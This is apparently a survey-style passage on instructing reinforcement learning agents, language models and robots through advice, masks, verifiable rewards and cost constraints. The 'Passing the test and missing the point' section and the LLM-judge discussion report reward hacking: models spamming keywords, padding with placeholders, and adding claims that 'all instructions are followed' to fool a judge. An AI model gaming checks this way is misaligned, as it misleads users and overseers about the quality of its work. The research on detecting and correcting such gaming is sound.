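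In a pole-balancing task, the new method reused advice about 28,000 times, while a memory that required exact matches reused it 18 times on average. The new method learned fastest early in training on this task and on a simulated four-legged robot, with or without full information about the robot's speed. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the extra training on the teacher's actions.

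The advantage didn't always last. In a version of pole balancing with continuous forces, the agent's performance suffered later, possibly because it was averaging old advice that no longer applied. On the four-legged robot, a looser definition of "similar" helped at first but eventually kept the agent from converging. The method was also sensitive to an advisor who was right only 90% of the time, because it checks whether advice was meant for a similar situation but not whether the advice was good.

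Asking at the right moments is another way to save the instructor's time. The agent of Golivand and colleagues measures its uncertainty in a state by the entropy of its policy,

H(s) = −Σ π(s, a) log π(s, a)

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. After each round of training, it asks about the state with the highest entropy until it has used up its questions. In the Atari game Kangaroo with one enemy, it could ask three times. Without advice, its final policy satisfied one of four reference rules. With advised actions it satisfied three, and with the relevant facts as well, all four.

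Using entropy to decide when to ask can lead a robot to ask in the wrong places. At the grid's start, up and right are equally good, so a well-trained robot may be undecided there, but an answer wouldn't help it. A robot that is confidently wrong won't ask.

The planner in *Learning to Trust* instead asks for advice when it expects the answer to help more than asking hurts. In Tag, with a random advisor and no limit on questions, an agent that assumed a good advisor asked about 22 times per game and scored −15.0. An agent that inferred the advisor's quality, treating it as fixed, asked 0.33 times and scored −11.3, close to the −10.8 of an agent without advice. But in another game, where each question deducted 1 point, the agents that inferred quality never asked, even when the advisor was nearly perfect, so they never found out how good it was. An agent that assumed a good advisor earned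 11.8 there, compared with 10.2 without advice.

### A harmless-looking rule

In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a baby kangaroo at the top. Golivand and colleagues' agent could learn a near-optimal policy on its own in a simplified version with no enemies. Learning got worse when the researchers added the seemingly helpful rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". The agent began climbing down ladders so it could climb up again.

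This happened because the program applied the rule by raising the Q value of "up" on a ladder until it exceeded every other action's value by a small margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1, γ = 0.9 and all other values are still zero. For an agent that has just left the ladder at the top, stepping back onto it is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and walking on towards the baby is worth 0, so the agent steps back.

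The reward is unchanged, but the result is the same as with a badly designed bonus, because an artificial increase in one Q value spreads to earlier states as a reward would. If the rule had changed only the probability of going up while on the ladder, it would not have raised the estimated value of returning to the ladder.

The measured effect was smaller than this description suggests. With the ladder rule alone, the final policy still satisfied all three reference rules, as it did with no advice. It satisfied only two when the researchers combined the rule with extra reward. Golivand and colleagues conclude that in simple environments it is often better to give no advice than to risk misleading the agent. The loop is a good reason not to write advice into Q values, but it isn't strong evidence against advice that affects only the agent's choices.

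### Noticing bad advice and phasing it out

These failures suggest several warning signs to look for during training:

- The agent keeps returning to the same few states and making the advised move there, while its task reward stays flat, as in the ladder loop.
- In test episodes, the agent does at least as well with the advice switched off.
- The advised agent starts ahead of an unadvised one but later falls behind it. This takes a second training run to detect. It may also be acceptable, as with the R-MAX agent that found a decent policy early and the best one late.
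- The agent earns a reward that the advice said was impossible.
- The agent still reuses stored advice often, although its own estimates have settled on different actions.

Fading the advice limits the damage even if nobody notices these signs. Liang and Cruz deliberately used a slow decline in the probability of reuse, and suggest a faster one as a possible remedy for the later problems. With policy shaping, a designer can fade the advice by raising the advisor's weights to a power w and lowering w from 1 to 0. In the three-action example, w = 1 gives the weights 4, 0.25 and 1, and a 65% probability of going up. At w = 0.5, the weights are 2, 0.5 and 1, and the probability falls to 42%. At w = 0, it returns to the robot's own 20%.

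A reasonable rule, though untested in this form, would be:

1. Start with w = 1.
2. Every 100 episodes, run 50 test episodes with the advice and 50 without it.
3. If the agent does at least as well without the advice, halve w.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, set w to 0 whatever the tests show, and keep exploring for a while.

The deadline is there because the tests are imprecise. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference between two sets of 50 episodes has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so moderate harm could easily go unnoticed. The agent has to keep exploring because it may have hardly tried the actions that the advice discouraged.

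Bans should not fade, and if advice protects the robot from harm, the test episodes without it belong in a simulator.

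## Instructing agents built on large pretrained models

The grid robot starts without a policy and has to learn everything from rewards and instructions. A large language model already has a policy, learned by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and can interpret an instruction such as "never enter the puddle". Putting that instruction in the prompt makes compliant answers more likely but doesn't rule out other answers. To make the instruction binding, or to train the model to follow such instructions more reliably, researchers use masks, rewards and limits on cost, as they do on the grid.

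### Text as a Markov decision process

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe text generation as an MDP. Its actions are tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary:

- The state x is the text so far.
- The action a is the next token.
- The transition appends a to x, with probability 1.
- A special token ends the episode.
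- The policy π(a | x) is the language model itself.

Because the state contains the whole text, it already records the order of events. An instruction like "Mention the key before the door" therefore needs no product MDP here, although an automaton is still a quick way to track that order. A program can compute exactly what text each token leads to, but it can't list all the states the way TempestPy does for small models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

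Constrained decoding is an action mask in this MDP. Before the model picks a token, a program finds the set S(x) of tokens that keep the text within the rules. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

π*(a | x) = π(a | x) / Σ π(b | x), with the sum over all b in S(x)

Suppose the instruction is "no commas" and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a comma, 0.3 to "and", and 0.2 to a full stop. With the mask, the probability of "and" rises to 0.6 and that of the full stop to 0.4. The program also has to block tokens that combine a comma with other characters. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) derives the same formula for a robot's actions and shows that it makes the smallest change to the model's probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that rules out every forbidden action.

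Making the smallest possible change at each step can still change the whole answer a lot. Suppose a model starts half its answers with "Take" and half with "Go", and 90% of the "Take" answers go on to use a banned word, while none of the "Go" answers do. If we sampled whole answers and discarded those with the banned word, about 9% of the rest would start with "Take". A mask that blocks the banned word only when it comes up leaves that share at 50%, so half the answers continue in a way that the model gave low probability.

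Looking one token ahead also isn't enough for an instruction such as "under 100 words". The mask permits anything until word 99 and then only the end of the text, possibly in the middle of a sentence. If the answer must also contain "interview" five times, the mask may have to force the last five words to be "interview", which would make the answer useless even though it follows both instructions.

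### Letting a program supply the reward

Training can teach the model to plan for such instructions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program tests the finished text:

1. Take an ordinary request, such as "write a recipe for tiramisu", and add one or more instructions that a short program can check.
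2. Let the model write several answers.
3. Run the checks and add up the rewards for the instructions that each answer satisfies.
4. Make the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers satisfy 2, 1, 1 and 0 instructions, their scores (called advantages) are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four satisfy the same number, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Instructions therefore need to be neither too easy nor impossible. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the difficulty automatically by adding instructions when a model passes too often and starting again when it passes too rarely.

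Pyatkin and colleagues trained on instructions from IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 types of instruction, and on 29 new types. They then tested the model on IFBench, their own benchmark, which has 58 types that were not in the training data. The table shows results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
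| IFBench (new types) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, rules about words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, rules about sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench, rules about counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The skill clearly transfers to new instructions, but less well than to familiar ones. Variety in training helped. Models did better when trained on up to five or six instructions at once, even though the tests never combine more than three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one whose training range included those limits. Leaving out all training instructions about length or keywords lowered the IFEval score more than leaving out those about upper and lower case, which barely affected it.

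The choice of training method mattered less for new instructions. In a comparison on the same prompts, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval, while DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored 79.7. On IFBench, which tests new instructions, GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO scored 29.3.

### Passing the test and missing the point

The fall in the AlpacaEval 2 score suggests that the model neglected the request itself. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The instructions required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several keywords. The trained model wrote the highlighted keywords over and over and never answered the question.

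Guo and colleagues describe four shortcuts of this kind: copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries, repeating a word or letter, and copying section markers without writing the sections. For example, a model asked for a blog title inside double angle brackets may write only the word "title" inside them.

Larger models can also satisfy a constraint while giving a poor answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the added rule that the answer must contain exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which satisfied the rule. Language models acting as judges gave this answer 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the rule. Among the leading models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give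 worse answers.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a recipe that never repeats a word can't be very good. But this doesn't explain the whole loss. In training runs on five small model set-ups, answers that satisfied the instructions both before and after training still lost 1.26 points out of 10 on average. Before training, the models could already satisfy those instructions with better answers.

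Researchers have tried three main remedies.

Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, using a general-purpose reward model to score how well each answer responded to the request. An answer that passed the program's checks got 1 extra point if its quality score was high and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, so most of the improvement on new instructions disappeared.

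Guo and colleagues give a reward only if the answer passes the checks and a language model also judges that it does what the user wanted. To measure cheating, they use "trip wires", trap instructions with known shortcuts. Trip-wire results never affect the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for avoiding detection. The intent check reduced the rate of shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. With the complete method, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval and from 62.6% to 66.8% on FollowBench, which includes instructions that code can't check.

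**Compare the answer with what the model would normally write.** Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. For a request x, added constraints c and an answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + a term that doesn't depend on y

The program's reward covers only the first term, which is whether the answer satisfies the constraints. The second term is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. Rewarding that likelihood directly encouraged repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the average quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

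Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards likelihoods within a range instead of rewarding the highest likelihood. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, set the lower and upper ends of the range, respectively. A new answer that passes at least one check gets a small bonus if its likelihood is within the range. It gets no reward at all if its likelihood is above the range.

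| Average over five set-ups | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Program's reward only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF keeps the answers as good as before but achieves less than half of the improvement in constraint satisfaction. It still seems better overall, because it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on broader tests of instruction following, while training on the program's reward alone did so in only 14. Penalising the trained model for moving away from the original didn't work as well. In one small model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

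### Keeping constraints apart from the reward

The designer can also give each instruction its own cost and limit, as in a constrained MDP. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with Lagrange multipliers and costs of 0 or 1.

Girgis and colleagues scale the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers, so that equal weights mean equal influence. The more obvious method is to combine them first and then apply GRPO's scaling. Suppose one of 16 trajectories breaks a rule, which gives the cost a standard deviation of only 0.24. If the reward has a standard deviation of 2 and both have a weight of 0.5, the cost then has only about an eighth of the reward's influence. Raising its multiplier also changes the number by which everything is divided, which affects the other rules. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge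 that their method no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian.

In a 10 by 10 grid with lava and a battery, separate scaling made training more stable and let violations rise towards the 1% limit. Combining first pushed violations close to zero, so the agent left its allowance unused. The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to drive in simulation. They set a target of 99% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction:

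| Training method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stayed on the road, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, scaled separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

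Because the overall score drops to zero after any serious violation, using it as the reward gives the model little to learn from when it breaks several rules at once, and this made the model worse. Separate limits worked much better. Even so, the best method fell far short of the 99% target for staying on the road in these difficult test scenes. It also made slightly less progress along the route than the model trained only by imitation.

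The same idea works for text. On school mathematics problems, the researchers rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, a method that balances several rewards. GDPO's answers were about half as long as the new method's, so it evidently gave up some correctness for brevity. PPO with multipliers did about as well as the new method, at 89.1%, but it has to train a second network to estimate values.

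### Learning a boundary inside the model

Nobody can write a short program that recognises harmful advice. Chen and colleagues learn the constraint from examples of text labelled "safe" or "unsafe". They run each text through a language model and record its internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to choosing a token. A small network turns these into a list of features f. Training then finds a set of flat boundaries around the safe examples:

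φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every boundary k

Together, the boundaries enclose a region called a polytope. Before the model generates each token, the program checks whether the current features are inside this region. If they aren't, it looks for the smallest change to the activations that would bring them back, then lets the model choose its token without blocking any particular word.

The researchers trained the boundaries on examples from the three most effective of nine methods for tricking a model into harmful answers, then tested three models against all nine. The attacks succeeded much less often than they did against most other defences, and the models kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Different boundaries also came to respond to different kinds of harm, which helps a person see why the system flagged a text.

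An ordinary neural network told safe from unsafe text more accurately than the polytope did (97.3% compared with 91.2% on Llama 2). The geometric form therefore isn't needed for detection, and its main advantage is that it is easier to inspect. It also lacks the guarantee of a shield, because the boundaries come from a limited set of examples and the program finds the corrected activations only approximately.

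### Robots that understand sentences

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a sentence such as "find an alarm clock" and outputs a robot's movements. SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains such a model with a constrained MDP and Lagrange multipliers. Its cost function counts events such as collisions and unsafe handling of objects. According to *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), that function exists only for SafeVLA's own simulated environment, Safety-CHORES, so anyone using the method elsewhere has to define a new one.

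Newer work criticises SafeVLA for limiting only the average cost. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this makes safety a soft objective and adds a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) still addresses safety through training. It estimates from images whether the robot can stay safe, and trains the model to earn reward when it can and to recover when it is near danger. A second model that interprets images supplies the safety scores, so nobody has to label costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reduced total cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

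*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) filters the actions of trained SafeVLA policies without changing the policies themselves. The filter checks whether an action seems safe and whether the robot could still complete its task afterwards. The second check matters because a robot can avoid every violation by standing still. The paper counts an episode as a "safe success" only if the robot finishes the task without a single violation, which is stricter than a limit on average cost.

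Exploration can be unsafe when training a real robot, as it was for the grid robot beside a puddle of acid. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that unsafe exploration has physical consequences that text generation doesn't. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this by letting the robot practise in a learned video model that predicts both progress and the risk of collision, so the robot's safety depends on how accurate those predictions are.

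### Temporal logic in pretrained policies

None of these costs expresses an order of events or a deadline. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train policies that generate a sequence of states, actions and rewards much as a language model generates text. The policies learn only from stored trajectories. The researchers turn a formula into an automaton and replace its yes-or-no steps with probabilities, so that training can adjust the policy towards satisfying it. The quantity to minimise is

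L = α L_logic + (1 − α) L_data

where L_data measures how badly the policy predicts the stored trajectories and L_logic is minus the logarithm of the estimated probability that a generated trajectory satisfies the formula.

On a grid with bombs, the formula required the agent to avoid every bomb and reach a goal. Without the formula, a Decision Transformer, one of the two types of policy, hit a bomb in every episode. Adding the formula made no difference when α, the weight on the penalty for violating it, was 0.4 or lower. At 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached the goal, and at 0.8 it did both every time. These sudden changes are unsurprising because the penalty is fixed for a given α. The success rate of a Trajectory Transformer, the other type, rose only from 1.8% to 4.7%. The experiments were small, with three runs per setting, and the researchers didn't compare their method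 with simply blocking the moves into bombs.

Yüksel and Aksaray leave the pretrained policy unchanged and mask its actions. Some earlier methods check only the next state, which is enough for "never enter the bedroom" but not for "reach a charger within 60 steps". Yüksel and Aksaray therefore train a second policy only to satisfy the formula. For each possible action, a program simulates taking that action and then following the second policy, and it permits the action only if the formula would still be satisfied.

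In the main test, three robot models had the instruction "find a laptop". A separate formula required them to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. The researchers ran each combination 200 times, with two methods of training the second policy:

| Robot model | Found the laptop, no formula | With formula, first method | With formula, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
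| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

With the mask, the robots satisfied the formula in every run. Without it, they never did, but they also hadn't received the rule in any form, so this doesn't show that they would have ignored it. SPOC lost the most, probably because it learned only by imitation and the mask took it to places its demonstrations hadn't covered. The guarantee requires a second policy that can satisfy the formula from the start and a simulation that exactly matches the robot's movements. This was true in the test but won't be on a real floor.

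### What a formula adds, and what no program can check

A formal version of an instruction is useful even when the model can read the original sentence, because it doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. When a rule is given only in the prompt, some models prioritise the rule and others the task. A mask enforces the rule in either case, and the owner can change the rule without retraining the model. In another test by Yüksel and Aksaray, the same robot with the same instruction looked for an alarm clock in the bathroom when the formula banned the bedroom, and in the bedroom when it banned the bathroom.

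However, most of what people ask for can't be checked by a short program. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real instructions have no easily checked answer, and that the ones in their benchmark can seem contrived as a result. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check instructions about length or format and a language model to check those about style and content. Without the language model, its score on CFBench, a broader test of instruction following, fell from 72% to 59%. Without the code, its IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 76.2%.

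A language model judge is easier to fool than a word counter. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), the judge gave a reward only if an answer met every item on a list of criteria. In early experiments, the model being trained added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. The researchers fixed this by adding a criterion against such claims. They also found that Llama 4 Maverick, before any special training as a judge, agreed poorly with people, scoring an F1 of 0.515 out of 1.

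| Instruction | What can check it | How an answer can pass and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| "No commas" | code, at every token | it answers a different question |
| "Under 100 words" | code that counts words | it leaves out the main point |
| "Use 'interview' five times" | code that counts words | it consists of the word "interview" |
| "Explain it clearly to a beginner" | a language model with a list of criteria | it persuades the judge without being clear |
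| "Don't give harmful advice" | a boundary learned from examples | the harm is unlike any of the examples |

An owner can often split an instruction so that code checks part of it. For "Write a short, polite reply", a program can enforce a word limit, but a judge still has to assess politeness.

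## Measuring the effect on the speed and safety of learning

To find out whether an instruction helped, an owner has to train the robot with and without it and compare the results. The comparison needs more than one measure, because an instruction can speed up early learning but lower the final reward, or reduce violations only because the robot has stopped moving. It can also take more of the owner's time than it saves.

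### What to measure

| Question | Measure | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | steps to a set performance | moves until the robot reaches the door in 90% of test episodes |
| | area under the learning curve | average reward over the whole of training |
| | final performance | reward in test episodes at the end |
| Safety | violations during training | puddle entries from the first move on |
| | violations after training | puddle entries in test episodes |
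| | average and worst episode | mean entries per episode, and the most in any one |
| Human effort | number of instructions | every sentence, correction or answer |
| | minutes spent | writing, checking and watching |

The measures of speed can give conflicting results. The invented figures below show the average reward in test episodes for a robot without advice and for one that always follows its owner's advice, some of which is wrong.

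| Invented example | Episode 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Advice always followed | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The advised robot reaches a reward of 0.75 after 200 episodes, while the robot without advice passes that level only at episode 400. The advised robot's average reward over the five tests, a rough measure of the area under the curve, is also higher (0.75 against 0.56). But its reward never exceeds 0.80, so the robot without advice does better if the threshold is 0.90. If both robots stay at their final level, the robot without advice also has the larger area by episode 1,200. Researchers should therefore choose the threshold and the length of training before they see any results.

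Theoretical work usually measures regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start:

Regret(K) = Σ [V*(s₀) − V^πₖ(s₀)], summing over episodes k = 1 to K

Here V* is the value of the best policy and πₖ is the policy in episode k. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The advised robot in the example keeps losing the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

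Violations can fall per episode while rising per move. An untrained grid robot wanders for about 59 moves per episode and enters the puddle about 4.5 times, or 7.6 times per 100 moves. If it learns to reach the door in 12 moves with one entry, entries per episode fall by more than three quarters, but entries per 100 moves rise to 8.3. The count per episode is more useful if the robot has a fixed number of jobs to do, and the count per move is more useful if it works all day.

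Evaluations also need to report violations alongside reward. Goodall and Belardinelli added two kinds of potential-based shaping to agents in a grid with coloured bombs. With their own model-free shield, one kind made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy, while the other made learning more stable and led to the best policy. With QL-λ, a comparison method, both kinds made the agent collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward but would have ranked first in a table of violations alone.

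### Comparisons that isolate the instruction

The basic comparison is between an agent that gets instructions and one that doesn't, using the same algorithm and training time. Both agents also need equal tuning. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the instructed agent and one for the other, a difference in speed or safety may come from the settings.

A second comparison is with an agent that receives the same information in a different form. The instruction "Fetch the key before the door" can help by giving the robot a memory of the key, by rewarding progress towards it, or both. The researcher can separate these effects by including "has the key" in another agent's state without giving it any extra reward. For "never enter the puddle", the researcher could compare a mask with a penalty on the same four moves.

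The next test gives the agent a deliberately bad instruction and measures how long it takes to recover. The instruction should be consistently wrong, such as always pointing away from the door, because scattered errors are easier to overcome. If the instruction is binding, the agent cannot recover, so the test is whether anyone would notice the mistake.

Each comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds. If a method fails in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all succeed and hide the problem. With 20 runs, the chance is about 1%. Researchers should report every run, or at least the spread, because an average score of 0.8 could come from five similar agents or from four perfect ones and one that learned nothing.

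### What theory says about predicted values

Experiments cover only particular tasks, so some researchers have tried to prove when advice must help. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, study a learner that starts with a prediction Q̃(s, a) of the true value of every action. This prediction might come from a simulator or a similar task.

The main condition on the advice is called distillation. In every state, the prediction for the best action must be at least as high as that action's true value. Consider the cell to the left of the puddle, with the move into the puddle banned. Going up is worth 0.66, bumping into the wall 0.59 and going down 0.53. (The theorem uses undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, but the idea is the same.) Different errors then have different effects:

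- A prediction of 0.1 for going down is far too low but harmless, because the robot shouldn't go down anyway.
- A prediction of 0.7 for bumping into the wall makes the robot try it until experience corrects the value.
- A prediction of 0.5 for going up breaks the condition. A robot that trusts the predictions may bump into the wall forever and never discover its mistake.

Errors of the second kind belong to the paper's "fooling set", F. It contains every combination of state, action and step where a wrong action looks at least as good as the best one really is, or where the best action looks better than it is. The learner has to explore these combinations but can avoid most of the others.

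To guard against advice that breaks the condition, the algorithm first explores without trusting it. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much. With S states, A actions and T moves in total, and ignoring logarithms and the length of an episode, the limits on regret are:

| Predictions | Regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| None | √(SAT) |
| Distillation holds | √(λSAT) + √(\|F\|T) |
| Any predictions at all | √(SAT/λ) |

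With λ = 0.01, good advice cuts the exploration term to a tenth of the limit without advice, but bad advice can raise it to ten times that limit. An owner who doesn't know how good the advice is has to accept this risk to get the full benefit.

The share of predictions that are correct is a poor guide to whether they help. Suppose there is one state with 100 actions, where the best action gives a reward of 1 and the others give slightly less, 1 − Δ. If the predicted reward is 1 − Δ for every action, 99 predictions are correct, but they don't show which action is best. The learner still has to test all the actions, and its regret is on the order of 100/Δ. If the one wrong prediction is instead about a suboptimal action, regret falls to about 1/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

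*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar trade-off for an agent that learns from one continuous run while its environment changes. An agent that sees the predicted values as well as a recommended action can switch between the advice and a reliable fallback, depending on which is better. This gives a stronger guarantee than recommended actions alone.

### What theory says about shaping

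Policy invariance doesn't say how soon the agent will find the best policy. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, show how a rough guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state can speed up the search. Their condition is

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

where β is at least 1. The guess may be too low, but never by more than a factor of β.

Their algorithm builds on a learner that gives rarely tried actions a bonus. It shrinks the bonus where the guess is low and caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a long corridor with the door at the left end. If the upper limit for a step to the right is below the true value of the starting cell, the robot can rule that step out after a few tries and never needs to visit the cells beyond it.

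The main term of the regret limit is proportional to the square root of the number of remaining states, so removing half the corridor lowers that term by about 29%. The smaller bonuses can reduce it further.

In simulated mazes, shaping helped much more in a corridor that was half useless than in one where every path led towards the goal. Values of β of 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values slowed learning, especially in corridors. If the condition fails on the only good route, the limit can make that route look worse than it is, and the robot may abandon it. The algorithm can choose β from a list by comparing the rewards each one earns. The experiments favour the method because the researchers made their guesses by rescaling the true values, which a real owner wouldn't know.

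Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, prove a limit on regret for potential-based shaping. It holds if each state's potential is at least the state's true value and at most H, the length of an episode. For each state-action pair that the potential helps to rule out, the limit contains H⁵ instead of H⁶. With 100-step episodes, that part of the limit is 100 times smaller. These are worst-case limits with unknown constants, so an agent won't necessarily learn 100 times faster.

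The paper also examines potentials calculated from recordings of somebody else doing the task. In one example, a robot is learning to walk, and the right step size depends on something only the demonstrator can sense. The true value of being stable is 5.5, and that of being unstable is 5.0. Values calculated from a skilled demonstrator's recordings are 10 for both, so the potential gives the robot no reason to become stable. Values from an unskilled demonstrator's recordings are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so the potential encourages the robot to become unstable.

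The solution is to assume the best possible result for every action the demonstrator didn't take. This gives 9.5 and 9.0, which are too high but in the right order. In other tests, on windy grids with lava, one demonstrator could sense the wind and crossed only when it was calm. Ordinary potentials led the learner, which couldn't sense the wind, towards the same dangerous route and slowed its learning. The corrected potentials led it to the safe route. Spoken instructions can have the same problem, because an owner who says "cross here" may be relying on something the robot can't detect.

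Even a suitable potential may not help if the learner starts with the wrong Q values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on these initial values and on the task's own rewards, so a test of shaping should report both.

### Studies with human teachers

Few studies measure how people experience teaching an agent. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh had 24 people aged 18 to 62 teach two agents by voice, in random order. Each agent had to find an injured person near a radiation leak and bring them to the exit.

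With the new method, the teacher said "up", "down", "left" or "right". The agent obeyed at once, kept going that way for a while and repeated the move whenever it returned to the same place. With policy shaping, the teacher praised or criticised what the agent had just done. People stopped when the agent behaved as they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue, and then rated it from 0 to 10.

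| Measure | Which method did better | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Newtonian action advice | 0.005 |
| Training time | Newtonian action advice | less than 0.001 |
| Average reward | Newtonian action advice | less than 0.001 |
| Steps per episode | Newtonian action advice | 0.004 |
| Number of instructions | no significant difference | 0.26 |

People also found the new agent more intelligent and its use of their instructions clearer. When they explained their frustration, they mentioned slow responses, feeling powerless and not understanding the agent's choices. They didn't mention training time or reward, so a method that improves only those may still frustrate its users.

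The study compares two complete systems, so it doesn't show which difference between them mattered. One agent received commands and had to recognise four words. The other received criticism and used software trained on film reviews to decide whether a comment was positive. A fairer test of the learning rule would give both agents the same commands.

The study also provides little evidence about long-term learning, because people stopped early. In simulations with advice on 20% of steps, an agent that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first than one that followed it for a single step, but worse later because it had stored advice that sent it into walls.

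*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) focuses on reducing the teacher's effort. The agent first learns to follow advice such as "go to this point" on practice tasks. A coach then guides it through a new task, and a second policy learns to copy the successful runs without advice. The researchers count each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one "advice unit".

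In a simple maze, the best form of advice needed an eighth as many units of human effort as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as ordinary reinforcement learning. These totals include the practice phase, which saved effort overall once there were four new mazes to learn. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning favours advice, because it counts every reward as human effort even when a program calculates it.

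Real coaches also tested the method, spending 30 minutes on each agent. On a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the coached agents did about as well as one trained on automatic rewards with 3,000 more advice units. On a grid task, they did slightly worse on average than agents trained from demonstrations in the same time. Each condition had only two or three agents, and all the coaches were researchers at the same university. In simulation, the method also stopped improving on some mazes that ordinary reinforcement learning eventually mastered after a million units, much like the advised robot in the invented example.

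Recent studies measure human effort in other ways, though mostly for demonstrations, ratings or physical takeovers. In *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a person could take control of a real robot arm when it made mistakes. The method discards training examples that would make the robot stop exploring too soon or teach it almost nothing. Over six tasks with one arm, it raised the average success rate from 66.7% to 84.2% and lowered the share of steps under human control from 59.4% to 50.0%. A lower share can still take more of a person's time if the training run is longer.

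The results for individual tasks are less certain. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test attempts per task. With 20 attempts, a rise from 65% to 85% is only about 1.5 standard errors. But all six tasks improved, so luck in the test attempts is unlikely to explain the overall gain.

*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) recorded total teaching time and failed demonstrations for 26 people. It also tested whether people who had taught with the robot's guidance later chose better demonstrations without it on a similar task. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) asked people about stress and found that jerky or unexpected movements were a typical cause. A count of instructions would not measure this stress or any later improvement in teaching.

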